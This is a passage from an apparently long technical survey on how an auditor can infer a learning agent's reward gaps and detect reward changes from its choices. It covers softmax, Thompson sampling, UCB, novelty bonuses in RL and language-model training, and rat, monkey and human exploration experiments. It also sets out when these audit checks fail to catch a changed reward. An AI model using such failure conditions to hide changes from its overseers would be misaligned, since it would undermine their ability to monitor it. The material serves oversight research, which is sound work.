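The inversion becomes unreliable as probabilities approach 0 or 1, because Φ⁻¹ gets steeper without limit. At a probability of 0.5, an error of 0.01 changes Φ⁻¹ by about 0.025. At 0.962, the same error changes Φ⁻¹ by about 0.12, which shifts the gap in the example by 0.034. If the true probability of a choice is 0.99 and the auditor happens to see only that choice, the estimated probability is 1 and the estimated gap is infinite.

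Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the agent picks an arm other than the reference and both arms have a probability above a threshold. A higher threshold makes the inversion more stable but leaves fewer usable rounds. These rounds also become rarer as the agent learns, so the best time to measure its believed gaps is while it is still exploring.

#### Estimating the probabilities

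The observer also has to estimate the probabilities, and a single choice reveals very little about them. The paper's main solution is to study agents that update their beliefs only after a batch of n rounds. The probabilities are constant within a batch, so the share of rounds in which the agent pulls an arm is an estimate of that arm's probability. With K arms and B batches, all the estimates are within

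√(log(2KB/δ) / (2n))

of the true probabilities, with probability at least 1 − δ. For four arms, 20,000 rounds and 95 percent confidence, this margin is 0.094 with batches of 500 and 0.043 with batches of 2,000. Larger batches give better estimates, but the agent then updates less often. An auditor who can run copies of the agent without letting them learn could get the same benefit without changing how the agent works. With an ordinary agent, the observer can only count choices in a sliding window while the probabilities drift, and Petriconi and colleagues test this but give no guarantee for it.

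#### The simulations

The main simulations used four arms worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, a noise variance of 1, independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and 100 runs per setting. Among batches of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 over 20,000 rounds, the larger ones generally gave smaller errors. The researchers also applied the method for 2,000 rounds to three agents outside the paper's family of agents, including Thompson sampling. The errors remained bounded but were not zero, and they were smallest for Thompson sampling in the settings with two and four arms.

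These results are encouraging, but the test of Thompson sampling was easier than a real audit. The observer knew the exact choice probabilities, and the researchers kept only runs in which the agent's probabilities stayed close enough to the approximation for their theorem to apply. One of their two error measures counts every unusable round as having no error, so it falls as the agent settles on one arm, even though the observer learns nothing more. An auditor should instead use the average error over the usable rounds, which levelled off.

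#### A wrong prior

Petriconi and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong prior by multiplying the observer's assumed prior variance for one arm by 0.25, 0.5, 2 or 4. The errors were largest early on and generally shrank as the agent gathered data. They were worst when the wrong prior was for the best arm, which enters every comparison. The formula for the widths explains why the errors shrank. If the observer assumes a prior variance of 4 when the true value is 1, the assumed standard deviation is twice the true one at the start but only 1.5 percent too large after 24 pulls.

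The error from a wrong noise variance lasts longer. If the observer assumes a variance of 4 when the agent assumes 1, the observer's standard deviations are 1.9 times too large after 24 pulls and approach twice the true value with more pulls. But the factor eventually becomes the same for all arms, so the error then only rescales the gaps.

### Why a changed gap can still have two causes

A believed gap depends both on what the agent wants and on what the world has paid it. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that choices alone can't always separate the two. They consider Thompson samplers whose payoffs are either a success or a failure. Some agents misperceive the payoffs, registering a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, where u and v never change. An arm that succeeds with probability μ then looks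 like one that succeeds with probability

uμ + v(1 − μ).

Such an agent behaves exactly like an unbiased agent with the same prior in a world where the arms really succeed at those rates. In the simulations, three methods of classifying agents by up to 800 of their choices were right half the time, no better than guessing.

If u is greater than v, the distortion only rescales the arms' values and adds a constant. If v is greater, it reverses the ranking. Suppose two arms succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and the agent registers every success as a failure and vice versa. It has the opposite goal, but it makes the same choices as an ordinary agent whose arms succeed with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5. An auditor who sees the payoffs can tell the two agents apart, because only the first moves towards the arm that fails more often.

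An auditor could also replace some payoffs with failures and watch how the agent reacts. Biechy and colleagues use such interventions to detect confirmation bias, where an agent discounts bad results from an arm it already rates highly. Their simulated agents became easy to distinguish within 16 to 27 rounds. But the test can't detect a constant distortion that always registers failures correctly (v = 0).

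### A check for sudden changes

Even without the payoffs, an auditor can work out how fast ordinary learning should move the agent's beliefs. In the standard update, which *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* also uses, a payoff changes the arm's estimate by

v/(v + s²) × (payoff − old estimate),

where v is now the posterior variance and s² the noise variance. If the agent's model is right, the difference in brackets has a standard deviation of √(v + s²). A typical payoff therefore moves the estimate by

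v / √(v + s²).

After 24 pulls this is 0.04/√1.04, or about 0.04. A sudden change in the believed gap from 0.5 to −0.5 would be about 25 times as large, so ordinary learning from one payoff could not plausibly explain it.

Ou and colleagues use a closely related fact to prove that Thompson sampling protects privacy. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, changing one of an arm's n payoffs shifts the arm's estimate by at most 1/(n + 1), which is again 0.04 after 24 pulls. The random draws partly hide a shift this small, so an outsider can infer little about any single payoff from the agent's choices.

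The auditor usually needs more than one choice to notice a change, and the agent may learn in the meantime. Over several pulls, the typical movement of an estimate is

√(variance before − variance after).

For 25 more pulls, this standard deviation is √(0.04 − 0.02) = 0.14, and it cannot exceed √0.04 = 0.2 however many pulls follow. For the gap between two arms, the limit is √0.08 = 0.28, so a move from 0.5 to −0.5 is at least 3.5 standard deviations, even if months pass between audits.

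Sometimes a few choices are enough to distinguish exploration from a change of reward. In the example, the agent picks B with probability 0.038, so the probability of three B picks in a row is about 1 in 17,000. If the first two pulls of B each paid one standard deviation more than the agent expected, the probability is still only about 1 in 8,000. If the agent's reward had changed to make B better by 0.5, and the agent had revalued the arms immediately, the probability would be 0.89. An auditor who searches a long record for such runs should allow for the number of places where one could start.

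### When the check fails

The check misses a reward change that acts only through new feedback. Suppose each payoff from B becomes worth 1.0 more to such an agent. The first pull raises B's estimate by 0.038 on average, no more than an ordinary step. The agent at first picks B in only one round out of 26, and B catches up with A after 25 more pulls. By then B's estimate has moved by 0.5, about 3.5 times the typical 0.14, so the cumulative version of the check would eventually raise an alarm. But the alarm may instead reflect a rise in B's payoffs themselves, and only a record of those payoffs can show whether they rose.

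The check has almost no power early in learning, because with a variance of 1, a single typical payoff moves an estimate by 0.71. These updates also stay large if the agent expects the arms to drift. With a drift variance of 0.1 per round, a typical payoff from an arm that the agent pulls every round keeps moving its estimate by about 0.32, eight times as much as in the example. An agent's beliefs may also jump without any change in its reward if it learns from something other than its own payoffs, such as somebody telling it that B has improved.

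A sudden change in the inferred gap may also come from a change in exploration. If someone multiplies the variance of the agent's draws by 25, the probability of choosing A immediately falls from 0.962 to 0.638. An auditor who doesn't know this will infer that the gap has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. With two arms, extra exploration can't push the probability of choosing the better-looking arm below one half, so a reversal is stronger evidence of a new reward than a shift towards choosing both arms equally often. With three arms, even a reversal may come from a change in the widths of the distributions the agent draws from.

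The choice of statistical method can also hide a jump or suggest one that never happened. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) tested methods that use only an agent's choices to infer how its beliefs change over time. Their simulated agents matched donated livers with patients by weighing eight medical features. For an agent that learned by Thompson sampling, a method that assumed Bayesian learning had an average error of 0.14. The error was 0.21 for a method that assumed one fixed reward throughout, and 0.33 for a method that divided the record into five periods at suspected change points and gave each a separate reward.

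For an agent that switched abruptly from equal weights to the correct ones, the Bayesian method's error was 0.23, hardly better than assuming equal weights all along (0.24). A more flexible method, whose only assumption was gradual change, had the lowest error, 0.15. The change-point method still had an error of 0.29, perhaps because it had too little data in each period. With only five runs per agent, small differences between methods mean little. But an auditor would benefit from fitting both a learning model and a more flexible one, and looking closely at the times when their estimates differ.

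Hüyük and colleagues also applied the flexible method to records of real liver transplants in the United States. They found that two blood measurements gained importance during the 2000s, after a scoring system that relied heavily on them came into use in 2002. They describe such changes as evolving knowledge. Doctors may have learned that the measurements were useful, but they may also have adopted a new goal because the rules changed. The method represents both as a change in beliefs, and Hüyük and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it identifies anyone's real intentions.

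## Optimism bonuses: exploration added to the reward itself

An agent can also explore uncertain arms without any randomness, by treating them as better than they look. The best-known rule of this kind is the upper confidence bound (UCB). In round t, the agent picks the arm with the highest score,

score(a) = m(a) + c √(log t / N(a)),

where m(a) is arm a's average payoff so far, N(a) counts its pulls, and c is the exploration parameter. The second term is the bonus. It shrinks each time the agent pulls the arm and grows slowly while the agent leaves the arm alone, so the agent never abandons an arm for good. Ties aside, the same history always leads to the same choice.

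### Why a single choice cannot separate a bonus from a reward

Suppose that at t = 100 an agent has pulled arm A 80 times with an average payoff of 0.6, and arm B 20 times with an average of 0.5. The bonuses are 0.240c for A and 0.480c for B. The agent picks B, the arm with the lower average, if the difference in bonuses, 0.240c, is more than 0.1, or c > 0.417. With c = 1, A scores 0.840 and B scores 0.980.

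An auditor who ignores the bonus will wrongly infer that the agent prefers B. This one choice can't reveal the mistake, because it depends only on the sum of average and bonus. An agent with no bonus that valued the arms at 0.840 and 0.980 would make the same choice.

Multiplying all the rewards and c by the same positive number multiplies every score by that number, so the agent's choices stay the same. If the payoffs are in cents instead of dollars, the threshold for c is 41.7 instead of 0.417. But rescaling only the rewards can change the agent's choices. Multiplying them by ten while leaving c at 1 makes the agent in the example go back to A.

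### What separates them over a sequence

The bonus depends on how often the agent has pulled each arm, whereas a change to an arm's reward is the same whatever the counts are. The table shows the agent's choice at t = 100 for three histories, assuming its estimates match the arms' values.

| Pulls of A and B | A worth 0.6, B worth 0.5, c = 0.3 | Same values, c = 1 | B now worth 0.7, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
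| 80 and 20 | A | B | B |
| 50 and 50 | A | A | B |
| 20 and 80 | A | A | B |

In the first row, raising c has the same effect as raising the reward for B. In the second row, the counts are equal, so the bonuses cancel and the agent picks the arm with the higher estimate whatever the value of c.

The two explanations also predict different sequences of choices. If c is 1 and the estimates stay at 0.6 and 0.5, the agent picks B 21 times in a row starting in round 100, then returns to A because B's bonus has shrunk. If B is now worth 0.7 and c is 0.3, the agent picks B for more than 20,000 rounds before it tries A again.

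The agent still picks B after 40 pulls of B, when B's bonus exceeds A's by 0.101c, and switches to A after 41, when the difference is 0.097c. The gap between the estimates must therefore lie between 0.097c and 0.101c. From this the auditor can calculate the gap almost exactly if c is known, or the gap divided by c if it isn't. With three or more arms, the ratios between gaps don't depend on c, so a change in those ratios can't come from a change in c alone. UCB therefore passes the separability test, but only if the auditor can compare choices made at different counts.

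This requires more access than the checks for softmax. The auditor must know that the agent follows this rule and have a record of its pulls from the first round. An auditor who starts watching at round 100 without the earlier counts sees 21 pulls of B followed by a return to A, which looks like a brief change of preference. (For learners whose assumed variances are also unknown, Speekenbrink's result means that even a full record can't determine the size of the bonus multiplier.)

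As with the other rules, the auditor also needs to see the payoffs to rule out learning. With them, the auditor can calculate both averages and look for choices that no value of c explains, such as picking B when both options have been tried equally often and A has the higher average. Equal counts seldom last in an ordinary record, so an auditor may have to arrange them, as psychologists do in experiments that vary information and horizon.

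### Estimating gaps from the timing of exploration

Guo and colleagues show how much an observer can learn from the pulls alone if they know the algorithm. Their first result is a limit that applies to any algorithm. It concerns arms that pay 0 or 1, with success probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75. For any such bandit and any arm other than the best, there is a second bandit such that every method of estimating the arm's value has, in at least one of the two, an expected error of at least

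1/16 × 1/√(expected pulls of the arm),

or 1/16 if the agent is expected to pull the arm less than once. This holds even if the observer knows the value of the best arm. The reason is that the agent's choices can't contain more information about an arm than its payoffs gave the agent.

The bound is useful mainly for how it depends on the number of pulls. For 100 expected pulls, it is about 0.006, whereas the average of 100 such payoffs has a standard error of up to 0.05, so even someone who saw every payoff would be far from reaching the bound.

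With two arms, the agent's regret is the gap times the number of pulls of the worse arm, so the smallest possible error is proportional to √(gap/regret). For a given gap, halving the error requires an agent that loses four times as much reward to exploration, which makes efficient agents harder to audit. High regret doesn't guarantee a small error, though, since an explore-then-commit agent can lose a lot of reward without revealing its gaps.

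For UCB agents, Guo and colleagues give an estimator that comes close to the limit:

1. Take the arm with the most pulls as the best arm.
2. For each other arm, find the last round in which the agent pulled it and still pulled the best arm at some later time.
3. Estimate the gap as the difference between the two arms' bonuses in that round.

This is the calculation from the example above, applied to the last switch. The worse arm had the higher score when the agent pulled it, but the best arm had overtaken it by the time the agent next pulled the best arm. Since neither the averages nor the bonuses change much between those two pulls, the difference in bonuses is close to the difference in averages.

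The expected error is at most a constant times √(log(n√K)/n), where n is the expected number of pulls of the arm and K is the number of arms. This matches the lower bound apart from the logarithm. The error of an observer who never sees a payoff can therefore shrink nearly as fast, as n grows, as that of an observer who averages all the payoffs. The guarantee applies only to long records. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and the paper's standard bonus, it requires about 71,500 rounds.

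The simulations agree with the theory. The main one compared two agents that explored by different amounts, using two arms worth 1 and 0.5 with a noise variance of 1, and averaged the results over 100 runs of 500 to 5,000 rounds. The mean squared error fell faster for the agent that explored more, but both agents' errors fell on the same line when plotted against regret. The line's slope on logarithmic axes was close to −1, so doubling the regret roughly halved the squared error. With four arms worth 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the worst arms were the hardest to estimate because the agent pulled them least.

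Guo and colleagues also tested the method in simulations based on real data. In one, the arms were 20 ways of charging a battery and the reward was the battery's lifetime. In another, the arms were up to 400 genes that might help a virus replicate. The estimates improved with longer records, and the number of genes hardly affected the error. In all these tests, the observer knew the agent's exact rule. If the observer doesn't know the constants in the bonus, the method still gives the ratios between the gaps, such as that one arm falls twice as far short of the best as another.

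The estimator assumes a fixed reward and gives one gap per arm for the whole record. To look for a reward change, an auditor could apply the same calculation to every switch back to the best arm. If all the gaps shrank by the same proportion, a higher c would explain it. If only one gap shrank, the auditor would have to determine whether the cause was a new reward or learning, which again requires the payoffs.

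### Why pull counts alone are not enough

An observer might hope to manage without the details of the algorithm. Efficient bandit algorithms typically pull a worse arm a number of times proportional to log T/gap², where T is the total number of rounds. This suggests the estimator

gap = C₀ √(log T / pulls of the arm),

with some constant C₀. Guo and colleagues show that it is inconsistent, meaning that its error doesn't vanish however long the record is. The right constant depends on the algorithm and can differ between arms. Suppose an agent pulls an arm 2 log T/gap² times. An observer who sets C₀ to 1 will estimate a gap of 0.5 as 0.35, and T cancels from the calculation, so waiting longer doesn't help.

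In a finite record, the formula can give the wrong gap even with the right constant, because it leaves out the best arm's bonus. If the agent with c = 1 continues to round 1,000 with its estimates unchanged, it will have pulled B about 187 times. The formula with C₀ = 1 then gives a gap of 0.192. Subtracting A's bonus of 0.092 gives the correct gap, 0.1.

An auditor could be misled if the agent's developer replaced one bandit algorithm with another. The pull counts would change, and an estimator that ignored the algorithm would produce different gap estimates even though the reward was the same.

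### Bonuses that become part of the value function

In the bandit rule, the bonus affects which arm the agent picks but not what it expects the arm to pay. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, contrast this with a common approach in reinforcement learning, which adds the bonus to the reward that the agent learns from. The bonus then becomes part of the agent's value estimates. The equation that Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) start from in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* shows how:

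V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × (average of V(s′) over the next states s′) + β/√N(s, a)].

Here r is the estimated reward, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. Since V(s′) includes later bonuses, the agent will take a long route through familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one.

Counting visits helps little in a video game because the same screen seldom appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore train a model that assigns a probability to each screen, and calculate a "pseudo-count" from how much that probability rises when the screen appears once more. If it rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the pseudo-count is 8.9. With a bonus based on this pseudo-count, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge learned to move through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, whereas most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

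*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaces the counts with a prediction error. One network with random weights stays fixed, and a second learns to predict the first one's output on the screens the agent sees. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar screens, and the size of the error is the bonus. The bonus raised the average score on Montezuma's Revenge from 2,497 to 8,152.

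A bonus learned into the value function takes longer to disappear than a UCB bonus. Suppose an agent can choose a left door, which gives a reward of 1, or a right door, which gives no reward but a bonus of 2/√n on the nth visit. The bonus is below 1 from the fifth visit on. But if the agent's estimate for the right door starts at 2 and moves a tenth of the way towards each bonus, the estimate stays above 1 until the fifteenth visit. If someone sets the bonus to zero after the first visit, the agent still goes right seven more times. In a UCB agent, setting the bonus coefficient c to zero takes effect in the next round. So a slow change in behaviour doesn't rule out a sudden change in the bonus.

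Morere and Ramos propose learning two separate value functions, Q for the task and U for exploration, and choosing actions by Q + κU. Setting κ to zero turns off exploration immediately. Burda and colleagues also split the value estimate into a task part and a bonus part. An auditor with access to either agent's internals could check which part had changed. The auditor would still need to interpret the task part carefully, because in Burda and colleagues' agent it estimates the task reward the agent will collect while also seeking novelty. That may be less than the agent could collect if it weren't seeking novelty.

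### Why the agent pursues a different objective

While the bonus lasts, the agent maximises the sum of task reward and bonus, and the best policy for the sum need not be best for the task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) state this formally in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* and illustrate it with an agent that follows a corridor full of novel locations instead of collecting nearby task rewards. A random-network bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, but in the game James Bond the agent did better without it. In *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, Sobol Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give an example in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal behind a wall, plus a count bonus with a weight of 5. The optimal policy for the sum doesn't try to reach the goal.

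Adding such a bonus to an agent's reward meets the definition of a reward change because it alters how the reward ranks policies. However, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some bonuses based on potential shaping leave the original objective intact.

Pursuing a novelty bonus and pursuing information about the task can be different goals. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the machine's display off. It can instead keep the display on, which shows random digits and colours and reveals nothing about the alarm. A count bonus rewards observations the agent has seldom made,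 and the display provides more of them. If the agent adds up its bonuses over 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips the inspection. Viteri and colleagues built this environment to make such bonuses fail, so it doesn't show how often they fail elsewhere.

An exploration bonus can make an agent seem to have acquired a new preference. Burda and colleagues found that after their agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that the agent still earned a bonus for such dangerous states because it had seldom reached them. An auditor who saw only this later behaviour might conclude that the agent had begun to value danger, although the formula for its reward had not changed.

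The count-based check also fails for some bonuses. If the bonus is the error in predicting the next screen, it never fades where the outcome is random, so it persists as a reward would, however often the agent chooses that option. An agent that Burda and colleagues trained with this bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random and the agent couldn't predict which room it would be in.

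### Whether the fading of a bonus is a reward change

Suppose the bonus does fade, and an agent that used to seek out unfamiliar rooms now goes straight to the goal. One can reasonably argue either that its reward has changed or that it has not.

On one view, the reward hasn't changed when the bonus fades, because the agent has followed the same formula throughout, task reward plus a bonus for the unfamiliar, and only its experience has changed. Bellemare and colleagues support this view by explaining the count bonus as an allowance for the agent's uncertainty about rewards and about where actions lead. The bonus then shrinks because the agent has learned, which is similar to the narrowing of a Thompson sampler's posterior.

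On the other view, the bonus changes the reward, because policies now rank differently on the numbers the agent is trying to maximise. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such bonuses as effectively altering the reward function. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* also counts them as changing rewards, but notes that this follows from its broad definition and that some readers may prefer to keep the term for deliberate revisions.

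The disagreement is about whether "the reward" means the whole formula or its current values. An auditor checking whether someone has tampered with the agent should use the first meaning, because the designer intended the bonus to fade. The second is more useful for predicting what the agent will do next. The first meaning is harder to defend when a developer lowers the weight on the bonus by hand, because a given amount of novelty is then worth less task reward than before, even if nothing has become more familiar. If a planned schedule lowers the weight, the schedule can count as part of the formula, but an auditor would need to have seen it.

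In practice, the bonus may not fade at all before training ends. A bonus of 1/√n takes 10,000 visits to fall to a hundredth of its initial size. Sobol Mark and colleagues measured the random-network bonus in two simulated tasks, moving an object with a robotic hand and steering a four-legged robot through a maze. It didn't approach zero in either task, and in the maze it rose over time.

Their remedy is to train a second policy on all the recorded data using only the task reward. In two walking tasks with sparse rewards, agents trained with the bonus reached the goal in 18 and 37 percent of attempts, while the retrained policies reached it in 48 and 98 percent. Results for the agents trained with the bonus varied widely between runs, so the exact gains are uncertain. In a separate comparison, policies retrained from scratch with the bonus did much worse than those retrained without it, which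 suggests that removing the bonus mattered more than starting from scratch. An auditor with the training data could use the same method to see what the agent would do for the task reward alone.

### Novelty bonuses in language models

Researchers now use such bonuses to train language models, which tend to give less varied answers when developers reward only correct ones. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, add a bonus of 1/√N (at most 1) for a final answer that the model has given N times to the same maths question. They call this a UCB bonus, but it changes the model's weights through training rather than only guiding individual choices. With this bonus, the models solved more of the training questions but didn't consistently do better on new ones. They had more success when the researchers subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant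 of 0.5, the bonus is positive for answers the model has given fewer than four times and negative for those it has given more than four times.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) adds a random-network bonus only for correct solutions, so any correct solution earns more than any incorrect one. The bonus can still change how policies rank. Suppose a correct solution earns 1, an incorrect one −1, and a novel correct one an extra 0.5. A policy that is right 90 percent of the time and always novel then earns 1.25 on average, more than the 0.90 for a policy that is right 95 percent of the time and never novel.

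Adding this bonus directly to the reward lowered a small model's accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 45.63 to 45.08 percent. It also left the model's general abilities modestly below their level before training. Punjwani and Goldblum therefore train a separate "explorer" with the bonus and pass its best correct solutions to a "student", which learns to imitate them and then trains on correctness alone. They repeat this for four rounds, lowering the weight on novelty from 0.75 to 0.25. The student reached 51.81 percent.

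Only the student is meant for deployment, and its reward never includes the bonus, so the bonus's falling weight doesn't change the student's reward. But the student learns from a different set of solutions in each round, which may change its behaviour. To explain a difference between students from two rounds, an auditor would need the explorers' solutions as well as the student's reward.

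## Experiments that reveal which rule an agent uses

The checks described so far depend on knowing which exploration rule the agent follows, and an ordinary record of choices often doesn't reveal it. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* reports that in a two-armed bandit task, UCB and epsilon-greedy agents picked the arm with the higher average reward so far in 91 percent of rounds, Thompson samplers in 88 percent and people in 89 percent. Experimenters therefore construct choices for which the rules predict different behaviour. Most of this work comes from psychology and neuroscience, where the agents are rats, monkeys and people.

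### Rats that make mistakes on easy trials

Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, trained rats to judge the rate of a series of clicks, flashes or both. A rat earned a drop of water by going right if the rate was above 12.5 per second and left if it was below. The rats made mistakes near the boundary, as expected, but they also made some at the most extreme rates. Psychologists use the term "lapses" for errors that persist however easy the task becomes, and usually blame them on inattention or clumsy movements. Across 17 rats and 347,537 trials, the lapse rates for fast and slow stimuli added up to 0.17 on average with flashes alone and 0.21 with clicks alone, but only 0.06 with both.

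A fixed rate of random choices can't explain why the three figures differ. To compare the possible explanations more directly, Pisupati and colleagues changed the reward on one side. If lapses come from epsilon-greedy exploration or slips of movement, they shouldn't depend on reward at all. If a rat sometimes misses the stimulus and guesses, a larger reward on the right should make it guess right more often, which reduces lapses on fast trials and increases them on slow ones. Under softmax, only one side should change. On an easy fast trial, the right port is worth its reward and the left port is worth nothing, so the rat errs with probability

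1 / (1 + exp(reward on the right/τ)).

The reward on the left doesn't appear in this expression. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a rat that errs on 10 percent of easy trials on both sides when the rewards are equal. The predictions for inattention assume that the share of guesses to the right moves from 50 percent to 70 or 30 percent.

| Explanation | Right reward 1.5 times larger: errors on fast / slow trials | Right reward 1.5 times smaller: errors on fast / slow trials |
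|---|---|---|
| Fixed random errors | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
| Inattention | 6% / 14% | 14% / 6% |
| Softmax | 4% / 10% | 19% / 10% |

The rats behaved as softmax predicts. Three rats got 36 microlitres on the right instead of 24 (6,976 trials), and their lapses on fast trials fell. Three others got 16 microlitres (11,164 trials), and their lapses on fast trials rose. Lapses on slow trials didn't change in either group. In a third test, with five rats and 34,292 trials, the researchers kept the usual rewards but also rewarded half of the wrong leftward choices on fast trials. This reduced the expected loss from trying the left port on those trials only, and again only the lapses on fast trials rose. The exploration model scored better than its rivals on the data from all three tests, by both the Bayesian information criterion and a similar score, AIC.

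In the experiments with larger and smaller drops, about 6 percent of trials were "sure bets", in which a light showed the rat which port would give a reward. The rats chose wrongly in at most about 1 percent of these trials, both before and after the change in reward. Frequent movement errors, or a general bias towards the bigger drop, would have caused mistakes here too. The result also counts against softmax with a single fixed temperature, under which a rat that errs on 10 percent of easy judgement trials should err about as often on sure bets.

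Pisupati and colleagues suggest that the rats explored more when they were less certain what each action was worth, as a Thompson sampler does. In another test, the researchers paired informative clicks with flashes at a constant 12 per second, a rate too close to the boundary to help. These trials were as noticeable as ordinary trials with both signals, so inattention should have been equally common, but the rats lapsed more often on them.

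The evidence that lapses depended on reward is fairly strong despite the small groups, because the effect appeared in three separate tests and reversed direction when the reward did. The evidence for Thompson sampling is weaker because the researchers fitted a softmax whose temperature could differ between types of trial, and changing rewards on one side can't show why the temperature differs.

Noise that looks like epsilon can depend on reward. With only two responses, an auditor can't check whether the non-modal actions are equally frequent. If the auditor estimated ε from the softmax rat's average error rate on easy trials, the estimate would rise from 0.20 to 0.29 when the reward on the right shrank, and the auditor would conclude that the rat was exploring more. Looking at fast and slow trials separately would reveal the mistake.

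The experiment also shows that lapses can help an observer distinguish a change in reward from a sensory bias. In highly trained rats that rarely lapsed when they had both signals, a change in reward only shifted the point at which they switched from left to right, just as a bias in hearing or vision would. But an observer can't always tell from lapses why a value changed. When Pisupati and colleagues temporarily silenced one of two brain areas on one side, lapses rose on trials where the correct response was towards the opposite side. For 13 of 19 sets of individual results, the best explanation was that the rat had scaled down the value of that response. The water reward hadn't changed, so an auditor who saw only the choices could have wrongly inferred that it was smaller.

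Lapses can also follow a pattern when no reward has changed. Ebitz, Sleezer and colleagues (2019), in *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses*, studied two monkeys that had to work out which colour or shape currently earned a reward. The rule changed without warning after 15 correct choices. In sessions where the monkeys lapsed more often while the rule was stable, they also stuck less with the old rule after it changed (a correlation of −0.52 across 89 sessions, though it was clear in only one monkey). When they lapsed, they changed just one feature of their previous choice 1.7 times as often as expected by chance, which gave them more information than changing both. The lapses seemed to come at random times, as under epsilon-greedy, but the monkeys didn't pick at random when they lapsed.

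### An option that only blind exploration favours

Another way to detect epsilon-greedy exploration is to include an option that is clearly poor and not especially informative. Agents that use softmax, Thompson sampling or an optimism bonus should seldom pick it, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent's random draws are as likely to land on it as on any other option. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* used this idea in a game where people picked apples from trees and tried to collect the largest total.

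Each trial offered three of four kinds of tree. The player had already seen three apples from one kind, one from another and none from a third, novel kind. The fourth kind was a poor tree, whose single visible apple was always the smallest on display. Each trial allowed either one pick or six. All the information stayed on the screen, so players didn't have to remember it.

Having six picks makes exploration more worthwhile, because the player can use what the first pick reveals in later picks. An apple of a given size is worth the same in both conditions, so the design changes the incentive to explore while holding the rewards fixed. With six picks, people more often made their first pick from trees they knew less about and from trees with lower expected value. They earned less from the first pick but more per pick overall. They also chose the poor tree slightly more often, but the evidence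 for this was borderline (p = 0.049).

The experimenters gave each of 60 people either a placebo, propranolol or amisulpride. Propranolol blocks some noradrenaline receptors, and amisulpride blocks some dopamine receptors. The propranolol group picked the poor tree less often than the placebo group (p = 0.005, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations) and less often than the amisulpride group (p = 0.034). Neither drug clearly affected how often people chose the novel tree.

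Every trial appeared twice, so the experimenters could also measure how often people repeated their choice. Suppose a player has a favourite tree in each trial but picks at random with probability ε. With ε at 0.2, they choose the poor tree 6.7 percent of the time and repeat their choice in 76 percent of trials. With ε at 0.1, the figures are 3.3 and 87 percent. People on propranolol were more consistent than those on placebo (p = 0.001), which fits a lower ε. But lowering a softmax temperature also makes people repeat their choices more, so consistency alone would not be enough evidence of a lower ε.

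The researchers then compared 12 models by how well they predicted choices that had not been used to fit them. The best model combined Thompson sampling with an epsilon-greedy component and a bonus for entirely novel trees. It gave people's choices an average probability of 55 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The estimate of ε was lower under propranolol in this model too.

The next two models kept ε and the novelty bonus but replaced Thompson sampling with an uncertainty bonus and softmax, or with a mixture of the two approaches. The task therefore gives better evidence that people sometimes choose without regard to value than it gives about how they explore the rest of the time. The drug might also have acted on something other than randomness. The researchers mention that noradrenaline could raise the value of gaining information, so blocking it would remove a reason to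 try the poor tree, but they note there is little evidence for this.

Dubois, Bowler and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, gave a shorter version of the game to 97 children and adolescents aged about 9 to 17. The younger groups relied more on value-free random choice, as did participants with more symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Without the poor tree, the same behaviour could have looked like weaker interest in large apples.

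### A regression with three terms

The two designs above test particular predictions. Another approach is to estimate how much each kind of exploration contributes to a person's choices. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* does this for two arms with a probit regression, which models the probability of choosing arm 1 as

P(1) = Φ(w₁ V + w₂ RU + w₃ V/TU).

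V is the estimated value of arm 1 minus that of arm 2. RU, the relative uncertainty, is the standard deviation of the person's belief about arm 1 minus the standard deviation of their belief about arm 2. TU, the total uncertainty, is the square root of the sum of the two beliefs' variances.

If only w₁ is above zero, choices depend only on the gap in value, almost exactly as under softmax. A positive w₂ is an optimism bonus that makes the person favour the less familiar arm. If w₁ and w₂ are zero and w₃ is one, the formula becomes the Thompson choice formula.

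In ordinary bandit data, relative uncertainty (RU) and total uncertainty (TU) tend to change together as the agent learns. To separate them, the experimenters told 31 people whether each arm was safe (it paid the same amount throughout a block of trials) or risky (its payoff varied around a fixed average). Swapping which arm is risky reverses the sign of RU but leaves TU the same, so a bonus should shift choices towards whichever arm is risky. Replacing two safe arms with two risky ones raises TU but leaves RU near zero. A Thompson sampler should then respond less strongly to a given gap in value, while the size of a bonus should make no difference.

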